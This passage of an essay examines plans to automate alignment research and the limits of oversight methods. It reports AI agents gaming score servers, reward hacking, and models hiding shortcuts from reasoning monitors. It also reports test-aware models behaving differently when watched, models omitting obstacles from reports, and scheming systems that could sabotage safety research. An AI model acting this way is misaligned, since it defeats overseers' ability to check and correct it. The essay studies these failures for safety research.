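A year later, OpenAI made this its official plan and set up a "Superalignment" team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever. According to the AXRP episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team aimed to build a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem, all within four years.

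Leike, now at Anthropic, restated the case in January 2026 in *Alignment is not solved*. He accepted that aligning a superintelligence might be extremely difficult, but thought human researchers didn't have to do it themselves. In his view, they only need a model that is as good at alignment research as they are, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. He expected researchers to be able to read and understand such a model's work, since alignment research is their own field. He also thought that if humans could have worked out how to align superintelligence, a human-level system could too.

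That last step depends on a condition, which Carlsmith addresses in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) by comparing two routes. In the first, people work out how to align superintelligence by themselves. In the second, they start by building AI that does every kind of thinking in alignment research at least as well as the top experts. Building such an AI is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if the first route is feasible, the second is too, and it is probably faster. If neither is feasible, automated research could still help by producing evidence that the problem is too hard, which would strengthen the case for not building superintelligence.

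Carlsmith also points out that once people have such a system, they could keep reviewing its work and step in when they see a problem, perhaps even after it has become significantly better than they are. So a developer could reach handover, with AI doing most of the work of aligning its successors, and still depend on an oversight method.

### What has to go right

The plan requires a system that can do the research, is not itself dangerous, produces work trustworthy enough to build on, and arrives early enough for people to use it before anyone builds something riskier. One reply to the 2022 post gave a similar list and added that the useful period must last long enough for the new research to matter.

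Carlsmith's essay *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025) gives a simple picture of how these conditions fit together. Carlsmith calls the most powerful AI a developer has built or deployed its "capability frontier", and the most powerful AI it can build and deploy safely its "safety range". The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety research extends the range, risk evaluation shows where it ends, and restraint keeps the developer within it. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave with patches of toxic slime. The explorers have a lamp that melts the slime and a weak flashlight for finding it, and they must be willing to wait until the way is clear.

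An oversight method's limit helps determine where the safety range ends. A method with a limit is enough only if automated alignment researchers fall inside that range and then extend it at least as fast as the frontier advances. Suppose a method is reliable up to generation 5. If the research requires a generation-4 system, the developer has one generation to spare, but if it requires a generation-6 system, the plan fails. Nobody can tell whether a limit is high enough without knowing how capable a system must be to do the research.

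Other developers each have their own frontier and safety range, so a careful company can meet all four conditions and still be overtaken by a reckless rival.

### Four ways that delegation can fail

Christiano, whose early work set the demanding standard for scalability, replied to Leike's post. He thought making sure early AI systems could do good alignment research was about as important as doing the research directly. But he saw four ways the plan could go wrong.

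AI systems might be better at causing trouble than at alignment, and so become dangerous before they solve it. Overseeing their research might be very hard, because people struggle to tell what counts as progress. Some of the work might have to happen in sequence, so that adding a lot of AI labour late could not make up for a slow start. And alignment might be impossible to solve, in which case people would want to find out early enough to avoid the most dangerous kinds of AI.

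Christiano offered these as reasons for people to do alignment research in advance. He thought the best reason might be that working on alignment is a great way to learn how to automate it, because people who are good at it know what to train for. Only one of the four problems concerns oversight directly. An oversight method with no upper limit would not remove the other three, because it would not make AI better at alignment, shorten a long sequence of experiments or solve an insoluble problem.

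### Is checking a proposal easier than producing one?

Leike's plan assumes that people can recognise good alignment research. He told 80,000 Hours that many tasks, including alignment research, are easier to evaluate than to do, and that this is why AI can contribute so much.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, disputed this in the replies to the 2022 post. Training a system to propose strategies that look promising to a reviewer also rewards strategies that fool the reviewer. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. Wentworth argued that evaluation is not easier than generation where this is the main problem.

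Christiano thought that how much easier it is to check research than to do it depends on the field. In mathematics, physics and computer science, he thought, recognising a good idea is far easier than having one, even without a formal theorem. In other fields everything depends on complicated judgements, and checking may be little easier than doing. He placed alignment somewhere in the middle. Wentworth replied that checking is easy in mathematics and physics because those fields have robust definitions of the things they study, which alignment lacks. Christiano answered that people can recognise a robust definition more easily than they can invent one. He added that if people can't recognise good alignment proposals, human researchers will also struggle to convince anyone that theirs are worth using.

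Another participant worried that people are too easy to convince. Informal arguments often look good but contain hidden flaws, as the history of cryptography shows. Designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, may have taken only about a tenth as much work as learning which attacks a good cipher must resist. Even now, nobody can prove that AES is secure.

A commenter put numbers on the dispute by supposing that, of all the proposals that could fit in a document of a certain length, 2²⁰⁰ would persuade a human reviewer and 2¹⁰⁰ of those are correct. A system that picked a persuasive proposal at random would then be right about once in 10³⁰ tries. The commenter guessed that even five years of study by an expert might only cut the number of persuasive proposals to 2¹⁵⁰, which would still leave about 10¹⁵ of them for every correct one.

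Christiano objected that most of the persuasive proposals a person could conceivably write are also wrong, yet people do write good ones. Wentworth answered that people who write their own proposals can see how they reached them, so they can trust the process and not just the output. They cannot do this with an AI system, whose real reasoning may be quite unlike the explanation it gives.

The counting argument is right about a system that aims only for approval, but developers don't have to build exactly that. If a system imitates existing alignment research and isn't trained further on reviewers' verdicts, it starts with the kinds of ideas that honest researchers have. One respondent made this point and thought that imitation alone could speed up the field substantially. The danger grows with the amount of training on reviewers' verdicts, and Wen and colleagues' experiments with RLHF suggest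 that a small amount is enough to create it.

Leike conceded part of Wentworth's case. He thought it unlikely that unaided people could tell all good proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. If they could, ordinary training from human feedback would be enough. He relied on the weaker claim that people with AI help are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. He also noted that rejecting bad proposals matters much more than accepting every good one, since a developer can use more computing to make up for lost good proposals.

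Suppose a system writes 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are good. Lenient reviewers accept 9 of the good ones and 50 of the bad ones, so only about 15% of what they accept is good. Strict reviewers accept 3 good ones and 1 bad one, so 75% is good, and the developer can replace the 7 good ones they rejected by having the system write more. Strict review works as long as the system isn't learning from the verdicts. If it is, it will gradually learn how to get bad proposals past strict reviewers.

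### Research that experiments can settle

Wentworth's point about trusting the process resembles Carlsmith's distinction between judging an output and judging the process that produced it. A reader can assess a string theory textbook by working through its claims or by considering the reputation of the professors who wrote it. People usually combine the two. A detective believes Bob's detailed alibi partly because it is consistent and partly because Bob probably couldn't invent something so consistent. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence.

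For an AI that does research, evidence about the process would come from studying how its behaviour carries over from work people can check to work they can't. Carlsmith's example is to train a system on physics problems of difficulty 1 and test it on problems of difficulty 2. The results give some evidence about how it would do on problems of difficulty 3, whose answers nobody can mark. This evidence is much weaker if the system is scheming, or covertly pursuing its own aims, because it might behave well only while people can check its work.

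How much people need this second kind of evidence depends on the research. Carlsmith divides it into three kinds:

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | Did a clear measurement improve? | Reducing how often a model flatters users |
| "Normal science" | Do experiments or mathematics support the conclusion? | Testing whether auditors can find a model's hidden objective |
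| Conceptual research | People think and argue about it | Assessing a threat that no existing system poses yet |

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the top two. People have a good record of evaluating science, and alignment researchers have better access to their subject than most scientists do, because they can inspect a model's internals and rerun an experiment at computer speed. People have a much weaker record of evaluating conceptual research. Philosophers often agree on which papers are good, but they can disagree about the answers for centuries.

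The plan is to automate the empirical work first and use it to make the conceptual work easier to check. AI researchers could test oversight methods with far more sandwiching experiments than human researchers could run. They might, for instance, keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialities can reproduce those results with the model's help. Or they could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure which methods help people find them.

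Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building an automated alignment researcher will take no major conceptual breakthrough. But he says the safety case for such a system is partly a conceptual project, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgement about risk. People will have to do at least that conceptual work themselves before they have a trusted system to do it for them.

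### Automated researchers with a score to raise

Two experiments from 2026 show what AI systems can already do when progress can be measured numerically. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to do weak-to-strong training. Each copy had a place to run code, a forum for sharing findings with the others, and a server that scored each idea by how much of the performance gap it recovered. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning the four most promising methods from earlier work and recovered 23% of the gap. The nine copies recovered 97% after five more days and a combined 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000.

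The methods did not all carry over to new settings. The winning method, which the copies had developed on chat tasks, recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on code. The runner-up recovered 75% on mathematics but made performance on code worse. When Anthropic tried the winner on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement. The company tested only one idea there, with a simple scoring method, so the failure may not mean much. But it fits the company's observation that the copies tended to exploit features of the particular models and data they were given.

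They also looked for ways around the task. One copy noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. Anthropic caught and disqualified such entries.

The second experiment tackled faults that developers actually want to remove from their models. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each method they proposed was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

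For each failure, the agents tried to raise a combined score on three to five tests. On each test, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. They then took the geometric mean, so neglecting any one test sharply lowers the combined score. Closing 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps gives a score of 40%, and closing 80%, 80% and none gives zero.

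| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the real goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in its data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group drive its answer | 60% |
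| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26% |

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents did not know about, and the gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. This is good evidence that the agents were changing the models' behaviour and not merely learning the tests.

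For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, after up to eight hours' work on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The agents could revise their methods after seeing scores, while the people had one attempt. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities, which a second attempt might have fixed. In a better-designed comparison, agents did no better when they started from a researcher's idea than when they chose their own direction.

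The test most relevant to Leike's plan was a small one at the end, in which Claude Sonnet 5 had to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had only about 2,400 examples, and training on it closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, in which one AI model tries to get another to misbehave. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

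So by this measure, one model did most of what a company's alignment training does for a model slightly stronger than itself. The whole plan depends on this step. But the audit covered only the ten failures, and Sonnet was working directly to raise the audit score, while the company's training had wider aims. The two models were also very close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on an index of general capability.

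Together the two studies strongly support the condition that AI can do the research, at least where someone has already found a good way to measure success. They give much less evidence about whether people could trust research that has no such measure. The title of a second version of Chen's paper includes this restriction, referring only to "well-characterized" failures.

### Research without a score

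Choosing what to study and deciding what a result means are fuzzy tasks, which have no agreed measure of success. Leike reports that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, although it focused its scalable oversight research on them for much of the year. The team doesn't know why, but its best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which it has reliable answers don't benefit from reasoning, so its techniques have nothing to improve.

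In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to measure one such skill, telling better research proposals from worse ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers rated them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was confident and saw a clear difference in quality. Other researchers' ratings agreed with that researcher's choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from guessing with so few pairs. Nearly all the other models' results were indistinguishable from guessing.

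Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

The human results are as much of a problem for Leike's plan. Before discussion, and counting judgments made with any level of confidence, the researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement reached 68% only after discussion and when counting only confident judgments, and the 77% also excludes proposals that were close in quality. If people disagree this much about which proposals are good, their feedback is a poor signal for training an AI system to choose between them.

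The researchers and the models might both do better with more time. A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* worked out that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the models could not search the web. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. The models also favoured proposals that closely answered the question in the prompt, even though the instructions said not to focus on this. The test measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which projects would succeed.

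Evidence from other fields points to a similar weakness. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with the papers that researchers in the same four areas later published. The models chose the same topics as the researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know who had written the proposals rated the AI ones closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success, so a hurried reviewer could overrate them.

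AI is much better at choosing what to try when the results can be scored. The agents that Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues tested did about as well when they chose their own direction as when they used an experienced researcher's idea. But they had a score to show which ideas worked, and there is no sign yet that models can choose well between safety projects without one. Christiano had thought something like this was realistic, with AI perhaps worse at some parts of alignment, so that people's efforts would still matter even if AI did most of the work.

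Leike thinks developers can work around models' poor research taste. They could train models on examples of good taste, or let models try many ideas that a better researcher would skip and then filter the results. They could also have models replicate the most interesting findings many times. Anthropic's nine copies of Claude are some evidence for the second approach, since they found a very good method mostly by trying many ideas that took few resources to test. But they could filter those ideas because each had a score.

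As a fallback, Leike would leave questions of taste to people. He says such decisions take only a very small fraction of researchers' time. If the fraction were 5% and AI did everything else instantly, the same people could direct up to 20 times as much research. This assumes that each decision would take no longer than before, even though the people making it would have done none of the work behind it.

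### Errors that nobody notices

A wrong conclusion about safety can do far more damage than a bad choice of project, which wastes time. Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan much like Leike's, in which each generation of AI helps estimate how likely the next generation is to be scheming. If this safety assessment gives a low enough estimate, the developer deploys the new generation and uses it to help assess the one after that.

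The plan fails if the first system is already scheming and sabotages the research. It also fails if nobody finds a way to align the next system, though then people at least know they have failed. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside and consider honest AI systems that produce convincing research with mistakes in it, which leads the developer to believe wrongly that it has succeeded.

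Human research contains mistakes too. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, an idea they gave up after experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity. Scientists correct such errors by continuing to test their ideas against the world. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct theirs, because deploying a dangerous system could be the test that reveals their assessment was overoptimistic.

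Bowkis and colleagues give four reasons to expect more undetected errors from AI than from people. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves the others. AI systems make mistakes that people would not think to look for, like the revealing file name in the eighty-page safety report. AI systems may also come to rely on arguments that nobody can follow. And because they share training data, and often the same underlying model, they tend to make the same mistakes.

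The last reason matters most when someone has to combine many results. Suppose a new model has a 50% chance of scheming, and ten studies each test it. An honest model always passes, and a scheming one passes half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming model passes all ten about one time in 1,000, so ten passes reduce the chance that the model is scheming from 50% to about 0.1%.

Now suppose all ten studies rest on one assumption about how models work. The assumption has a 10% chance of being false, in which case a scheming model passes every test. After ten passes, the chance that the model is scheming is then about 9%, roughly 90 times the earlier figure. Another hundred studies with the same assumption would barely lower it. These numbers are invented, but a developer could be badly overconfident in this way even though no single study contains a mistake.

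The two experiments on automated research suggest that this concern is realistic. Of the methods that Chen Yueh-Han's agents proposed, 98% of those for sycophancy used the same basic technique, and 95% of those for power seeking shared another. Anthropic's copies of Claude quickly settled on similar ideas unless the researchers gave each a different starting point. Such similarity does little harm when a test shows which ideas work, but it is a serious weakness when the evidence is agreement between studies.

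It also weakens Leike's suggestion of having models replicate a result many times, because copies of one model may repeat the same misjudgement. A reader of *Alignment is not solved* similarly objected that human science is trustworthy because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, and that a field staffed by one model would lose this protection. People also can't simply check the fuzzy parts of the work themselves, because there are so many. For example, a model that writes code for an experiment makes dozens of small judgements about what to plot and which patterns to mention.

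Existing oversight methods don't solve the problem of combining evidence. Debate and amplification rely on the answers to smaller questions being easy to combine, but a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on one another in ways nobody fully knows. Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, consider current protocols unsuitable for this. Some smaller questions, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another, can also remain fuzzy. Breaking up the question still helps if people judge the parts better than the whole, but it is unclear how often they do in alignment research.

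One of their suggestions is to have an AI system condense a large body of research into a few new studies, chosen so that a second system can predict the original conclusions from them. People would have much less to read and fewer hidden connections to worry about. Another is to have one team prompt an AI system to hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team try to find them with AI help.

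Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect errors in automated alignment research, but they don't estimate how many there will be or how often one would be serious enough to reverse a conclusion about safety. Their argument therefore doesn't show that the research will go wrong. It does undermine Leike's assumption that people can supervise the work because it is in their own field, since experts can follow every page of a report and still misjudge how much it proves.

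### Useful before dangerous

Even if AI can produce trustworthy alignment research, it has to do so before AI systems become dangerous. In the 2022 discussion, one commenter guessed that people would get useful alignment work from superhuman systems for five to ten years or more before those systems became deceptive. Another participant said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, held the opposite view, that any AI smart enough to help with alignment would already be trying to kill people.

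Neither prediction looks right so far. Models were showing high rates of deception in tests by 2025, and Leike writes that he was getting pretty nervous that year, but then saw rapid improvement. In Anthropic's tests, one kind of harmful behaviour by models working as agents fell to almost zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards, after fairly simple changes to training. Meanwhile, Claude came to write almost all the research code. Useful systems did misbehave, but developers could see this and reduce much of it.

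Developers can no longer argue that these systems are safe because they are weak. OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted at length in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates the model "High" for AI self-improvement and "Critical" for cybersecurity. The model is also more likely than its predecessor to leave known obstacles out of its reports, which is a problem if it does research. Developers who want alignment research from such models must now rely on training and monitoring to keep them safe, so oversight also has to ensure that the system is not dangerous.

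Speed is a separate difficulty. Chen Yueh-Han's agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to test. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues expect that harder failures will appear only when models work on their own for days, and that alignment may then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Christiano describes the same problem with work that has to happen in sequence. If a project takes twelve months and three of them are experiments that nobody can shorten, AI that does the rest 20 times as fast cuts the total to about three and a half months, so the whole project goes only about three and a half times as fast.

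The time available to replace an oversight method depends on the pace of AI development as well as on the method itself. Suppose automated alignment researchers become useful at generation 2 and the current method fails at generation 4. With a new generation every six months, they have a year to find a replacement. If AI speeds up its own development to one generation a month, they have two months, and a three-week review by human experts would take about a third of that.

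## Would anyone notice that a method had passed its limit?

A developer with two months to replace an oversight method has to know when the two months have begun. People would notice if obviously bad reports started getting through. It is more dangerous for a method to keep approving work after its approval has become weak evidence that the work is good. Relying on a limited method is safe only if people know where its limit lies or can see it failing.

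### A rising score and falling quality

Irving gives an example from the board game Go. If developers train a Go program against one opponent of fixed, modest strength, it soon wins, but by learning bad habits that only work against that opponent. A strong player would beat it easily, but someone who looked only at its record against its training opponent would see steady improvement. Irving told 80,000 Hours that people are prone to this too, and that as an amateur he got worse at Go if he played too many weak opponents with a large handicap.

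An overseer whose judgements serve as the reward in training is in the position of that weak opponent. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effects in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its score as the true quality of an answer. They trained smaller reward models to predict which of two answers the large one would choose, then optimised language models against the smaller reward models.

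They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, called best-of-n, generates n answers and keeps the one the judge scores highest. Both ways, the true score rose, peaked and then fell, while the judge's score kept rising. Two formulas describe the true score, R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far optimisation has moved the outputs from those of the original model. For best-of-n, the KL divergence equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly the judge's errors reduce it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

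This example of the curve uses invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25, and assumes that the judge's score equals d. (In the experiments, the score eventually grew roughly in proportion to d.) A score of 0 means an average answer from the original model.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Judge's score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
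| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0.00 |

True quality peaks at d = α/2β, which is 2 here, or about 150 answers. A developer normally sees only the middle column, which gives no reason to stop at 150. With 24 million answers to choose from, the answer the judge scores highest is no better than one picked at random, yet its score is twice that of the answer chosen at the peak.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in quality mostly to answers unlike any the judge saw in training. For example, a judge may have learned that longer answers are better, because in its training examples they were, and keep rewarding length long after it stops helping. Random errors alone would not produce this curve. If the judge's score were true quality plus independent noise of equal variance, both normally distributed, half of every gain in the score would on average be a real gain in quality,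 so quality would not fall as the score rose.

A judge's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its limit. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the judge's accuracy among the best answers is what matters. A judge might agree with experts on 95% of ordinary answers and still be useless for ranking the unusual ones that heavy optimisation produces.

In Gao's experiments, larger judges and more training data gave better true scores. More surprisingly, making the optimised model about five times larger did not make the true score peak any earlier. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that a more capable system does not necessarily exploit its judge sooner. But the team compared only two sizes, and neither model could deliberately manipulate the judge. Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may break down for models that can.

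### Later versions of the experiment

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of curve in methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of feedback can support. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the judge and K is the permitted KL divergence, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

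√min(log M, K)

Once the amount of optimisation, K, exceeds about log M, where M is the number of comparisons, the data no longer support further optimisation, which risks making the answers worse. Doubling the safe amount of optimisation therefore means squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to a million. The predicted dependence on M fitted well in experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, though the preferences came from a large model rather than people. If the rule holds for human feedback, developers can raise a judge's limit by collecting more of it, but the amount they need rises steeply.

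Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, studied a set-up closer to current practice, where an AI judge marks answers against a checklist. They trained a model on medical questions using a cheap judge. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge that cost about 20 times as much also marked the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both judges' scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. It then fell, while the cheap judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

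The stronger judge makes mistakes too, but a constant bias would shift its whole curve up or down and could not make it fall while the other curve rose. Yang and colleagues also found that ignoring a random selection of the checklist's criteria at each training step partly remedied the problem. On the science questions, ignoring about half of them reduced the fall from 21.5 points to 16.4.

They could see the turn only because they had a better judge. When a system is more capable than every available judge, nobody can plot the second curve that would reveal the turn.

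### Will flaws appear while people can still fix them?

DeepMind's plan relies on AI progress being roughly continuous, so that mistaken assumptions are revealed before they become disastrous. Shah and colleagues write that if developers went in a single step from chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, they would very likely hit a major unforeseen problem.

Irving expects something like a jump even if capabilities don't jump. The evidence that today's models behave acceptably comes from training them on work that people can still judge. Above human level, people will no longer understand what the systems are doing, and developers have no data on how training turns out then. He has disagreed about this with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, since they sketched it on blackboards at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought a model trained on good behaviour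 would keep behaving well as developers scaled it up.

Irving's doubts come partly from a DeepMind project called Sparrow. In about 2022, his team trained a model to answer factual questions, and it was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. When they then taught it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. His interviewer suggested that more capable models would not make this mistake. Irving agreed that generalisation may improve with capability but thought developers were relying on this too heavily.

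These two positions are more compatible than they look, because continuity is about what AI systems can do and Irving's point is about what people can check. A smooth change in AI capabilities can cause a steep fall in people's ability to check the work. Suppose a reviewer must correctly follow all 20 steps of a report's argument to reach the right verdict. If they follow each step with 99% reliability, they get through the whole argument 82% of the time. At 95% per step, that falls to 36%, and at 90% to 12%. The review would therefore stop working if the reports became only slightly harder to follow.

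A developer who regularly tests reviewers on reports with known flaws would probably anticipate this fall, but one who only asks reviewers how confident they feel might miss it. Continuity therefore helps people find flaws in time only if they measure the right thing early enough.

### The first dangerous system

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks gradual progress will not solve the main problem. Engineers usually make a technology safe by letting early versions fail and correcting the faults. He argues that this stops working with the first AI system powerful enough to kill everyone or take control, because nobody gets a second try if the alignment method fails. The method must work on that system the first time, even though every earlier test involved a weaker one.

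Christiano agrees that such a failure could be final, but he disagrees that earlier experience is useless. He replies that people can look for methods that have no particular reason to fail just when failure becomes catastrophic. For example, if a method's main weakness is that reviewers get tired and skim long documents, the weakness will also show up with harmless systems, and developers can measure and fix it there. Success over many generations of systems is then evidence about the next one, because nothing relevant to the method changes when the system becomes dangerous.

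There is reason to expect other methods to fail at exactly that point. Suppose a developer trusts a system because it has always behaved well when people could have caught and corrected it. A scheming system could keep behaving well until misbehaviour was likely to succeed. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest against methods that rely on past good behaviour.

So Christiano's reply lets developers compare methods by asking, for each one, whether the abilities that would make a system dangerous would also defeat the method. It does not guarantee that a suitable method exists. Irving gives a reason to take small failures seriously in the meantime. He sees no strong argument that a model that takes shortcuts on minor tasks would start behaving well once it discovered that it could do something much worse.

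### Warnings that people miss

A flaw that appears in time is useful only if someone recognises it. Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* describes two times Anthropic intervened in its own training in 2026. In February, it undid three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had learned to pile up caveats, which raised its score for honesty. That spring, the company found that it was creating training environments, the automatically graded tasks on which models practise, faster than it could check them. In April, it froze changes to these environments for about a month while it rebuilt the review process.

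More than 10% of the environments had some problem. Human reviewers had seen alerts about some of these and dismissed them as false alarms. The episode partly supports DeepMind's view, since the flaws appeared while the company could still correct them. But an ordinary volume of material was enough to overwhelm its checks, even without flaws too subtle to understand.

Developers also look for warnings in a model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google considers monitoring this text one of its most effective techniques. But training can make the text less informative.

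Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an analysis from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). To estimate the effect of training on written reasoning, Google examined an existing training run. At the start, the model took 11.2% of its shortcuts without mentioning them. By the end, the share was 36.4%. Features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common during the run, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, then every 100 at the start became 126 by the end:

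| Shortcuts | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Counting the mentioned shortcuts would have shown a small improvement, and searching for suspicious words would have shown a large one, even though the behaviour was getting worse. This is over-optimisation of a judge again, but here the training was weakening the warning system itself.

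In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the training pressure on the reasoning probably caused the decline. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the percentages may not carry over to larger runs. Shah and colleagues had warned in 2025 that training against a monitor could teach a system to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors.

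That policy may not be enough to keep written reasoning informative. Mowshowitz reports that Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but that the model can often defeat monitoring when it has an incentive to. Defeating monitoring hurts its performance on hard tasks, which gives developers some protection on tasks that require long reasoning. Cheng adds that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has unusually strong control over what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test that measures such control did not yet exist.

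### Models that recognise a test

Test results can also warn that a method has passed its limit, but they are harder to interpret when a model can tell it is being tested. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about oversight or feedback outside the task. Metagaming is not harmful in itself, but a model would have to do it to evade monitoring, and OpenAI cautions that metagaming may not stay visible in written reasoning.

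According to Mowshowitz, Argon is much more aware of being tested than Google's earlier models, though it is unclear how much this affects its results. Google can't rule out that, without extra safeguards, Argon is approaching the level of stealth and situational awareness at which a model might evade human oversight. Mowshowitz quotes a passage in which Argon rejects a form of cheating because it would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". Argon behaved well, but the reason it gave would not apply where it expected nobody to find out.

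A model that believes it is being tested can behave better or worse than it otherwise would. The post *models may behave worse when eval aware* reports that a Gemini model took fewer unethical actions when it concluded that it was in a safety test or a trap. In such cases, tests make a model look better than it is.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Anthropic found the opposite pattern in a model it had deliberately trained on 80 flawed environments that rewarded cheating. On alignment tests that did not involve grading, the model did no worse than ordinary Claude. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But Anthropic could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible, so ordinary alignment tests would have missed the problem. Anthropic's released models did not show the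 dangerous behaviour that this one did in simulations.

A developer therefore cannot correct for awareness by marking down every good result by a fixed amount. Awareness can also create a false trend. Suppose a model misbehaves 0.1% of the time when it recognises a test and 5% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 80% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is about 1.1%. If the next model has the same two rates but recognises 98% of tests, the measured rate falls to about 0.2%. The developer sees a fivefold improvement, but in real use both models would still misbehave 5% of the time when they believed they weren't being tested.

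This makes some encouraging recent figures hard to interpret. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from the security company Gray Swan, which measured how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each had 4.1%. Several other developers' models were above 10%. The best models may well cheat less than before, but we can't tell from the rates alone how much of the difference comes from recognising the scenarios. Even at 0.8%, an agent that had 125 opportunities to cheat in a week would take about one of them.

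### Looking for the limit in advance

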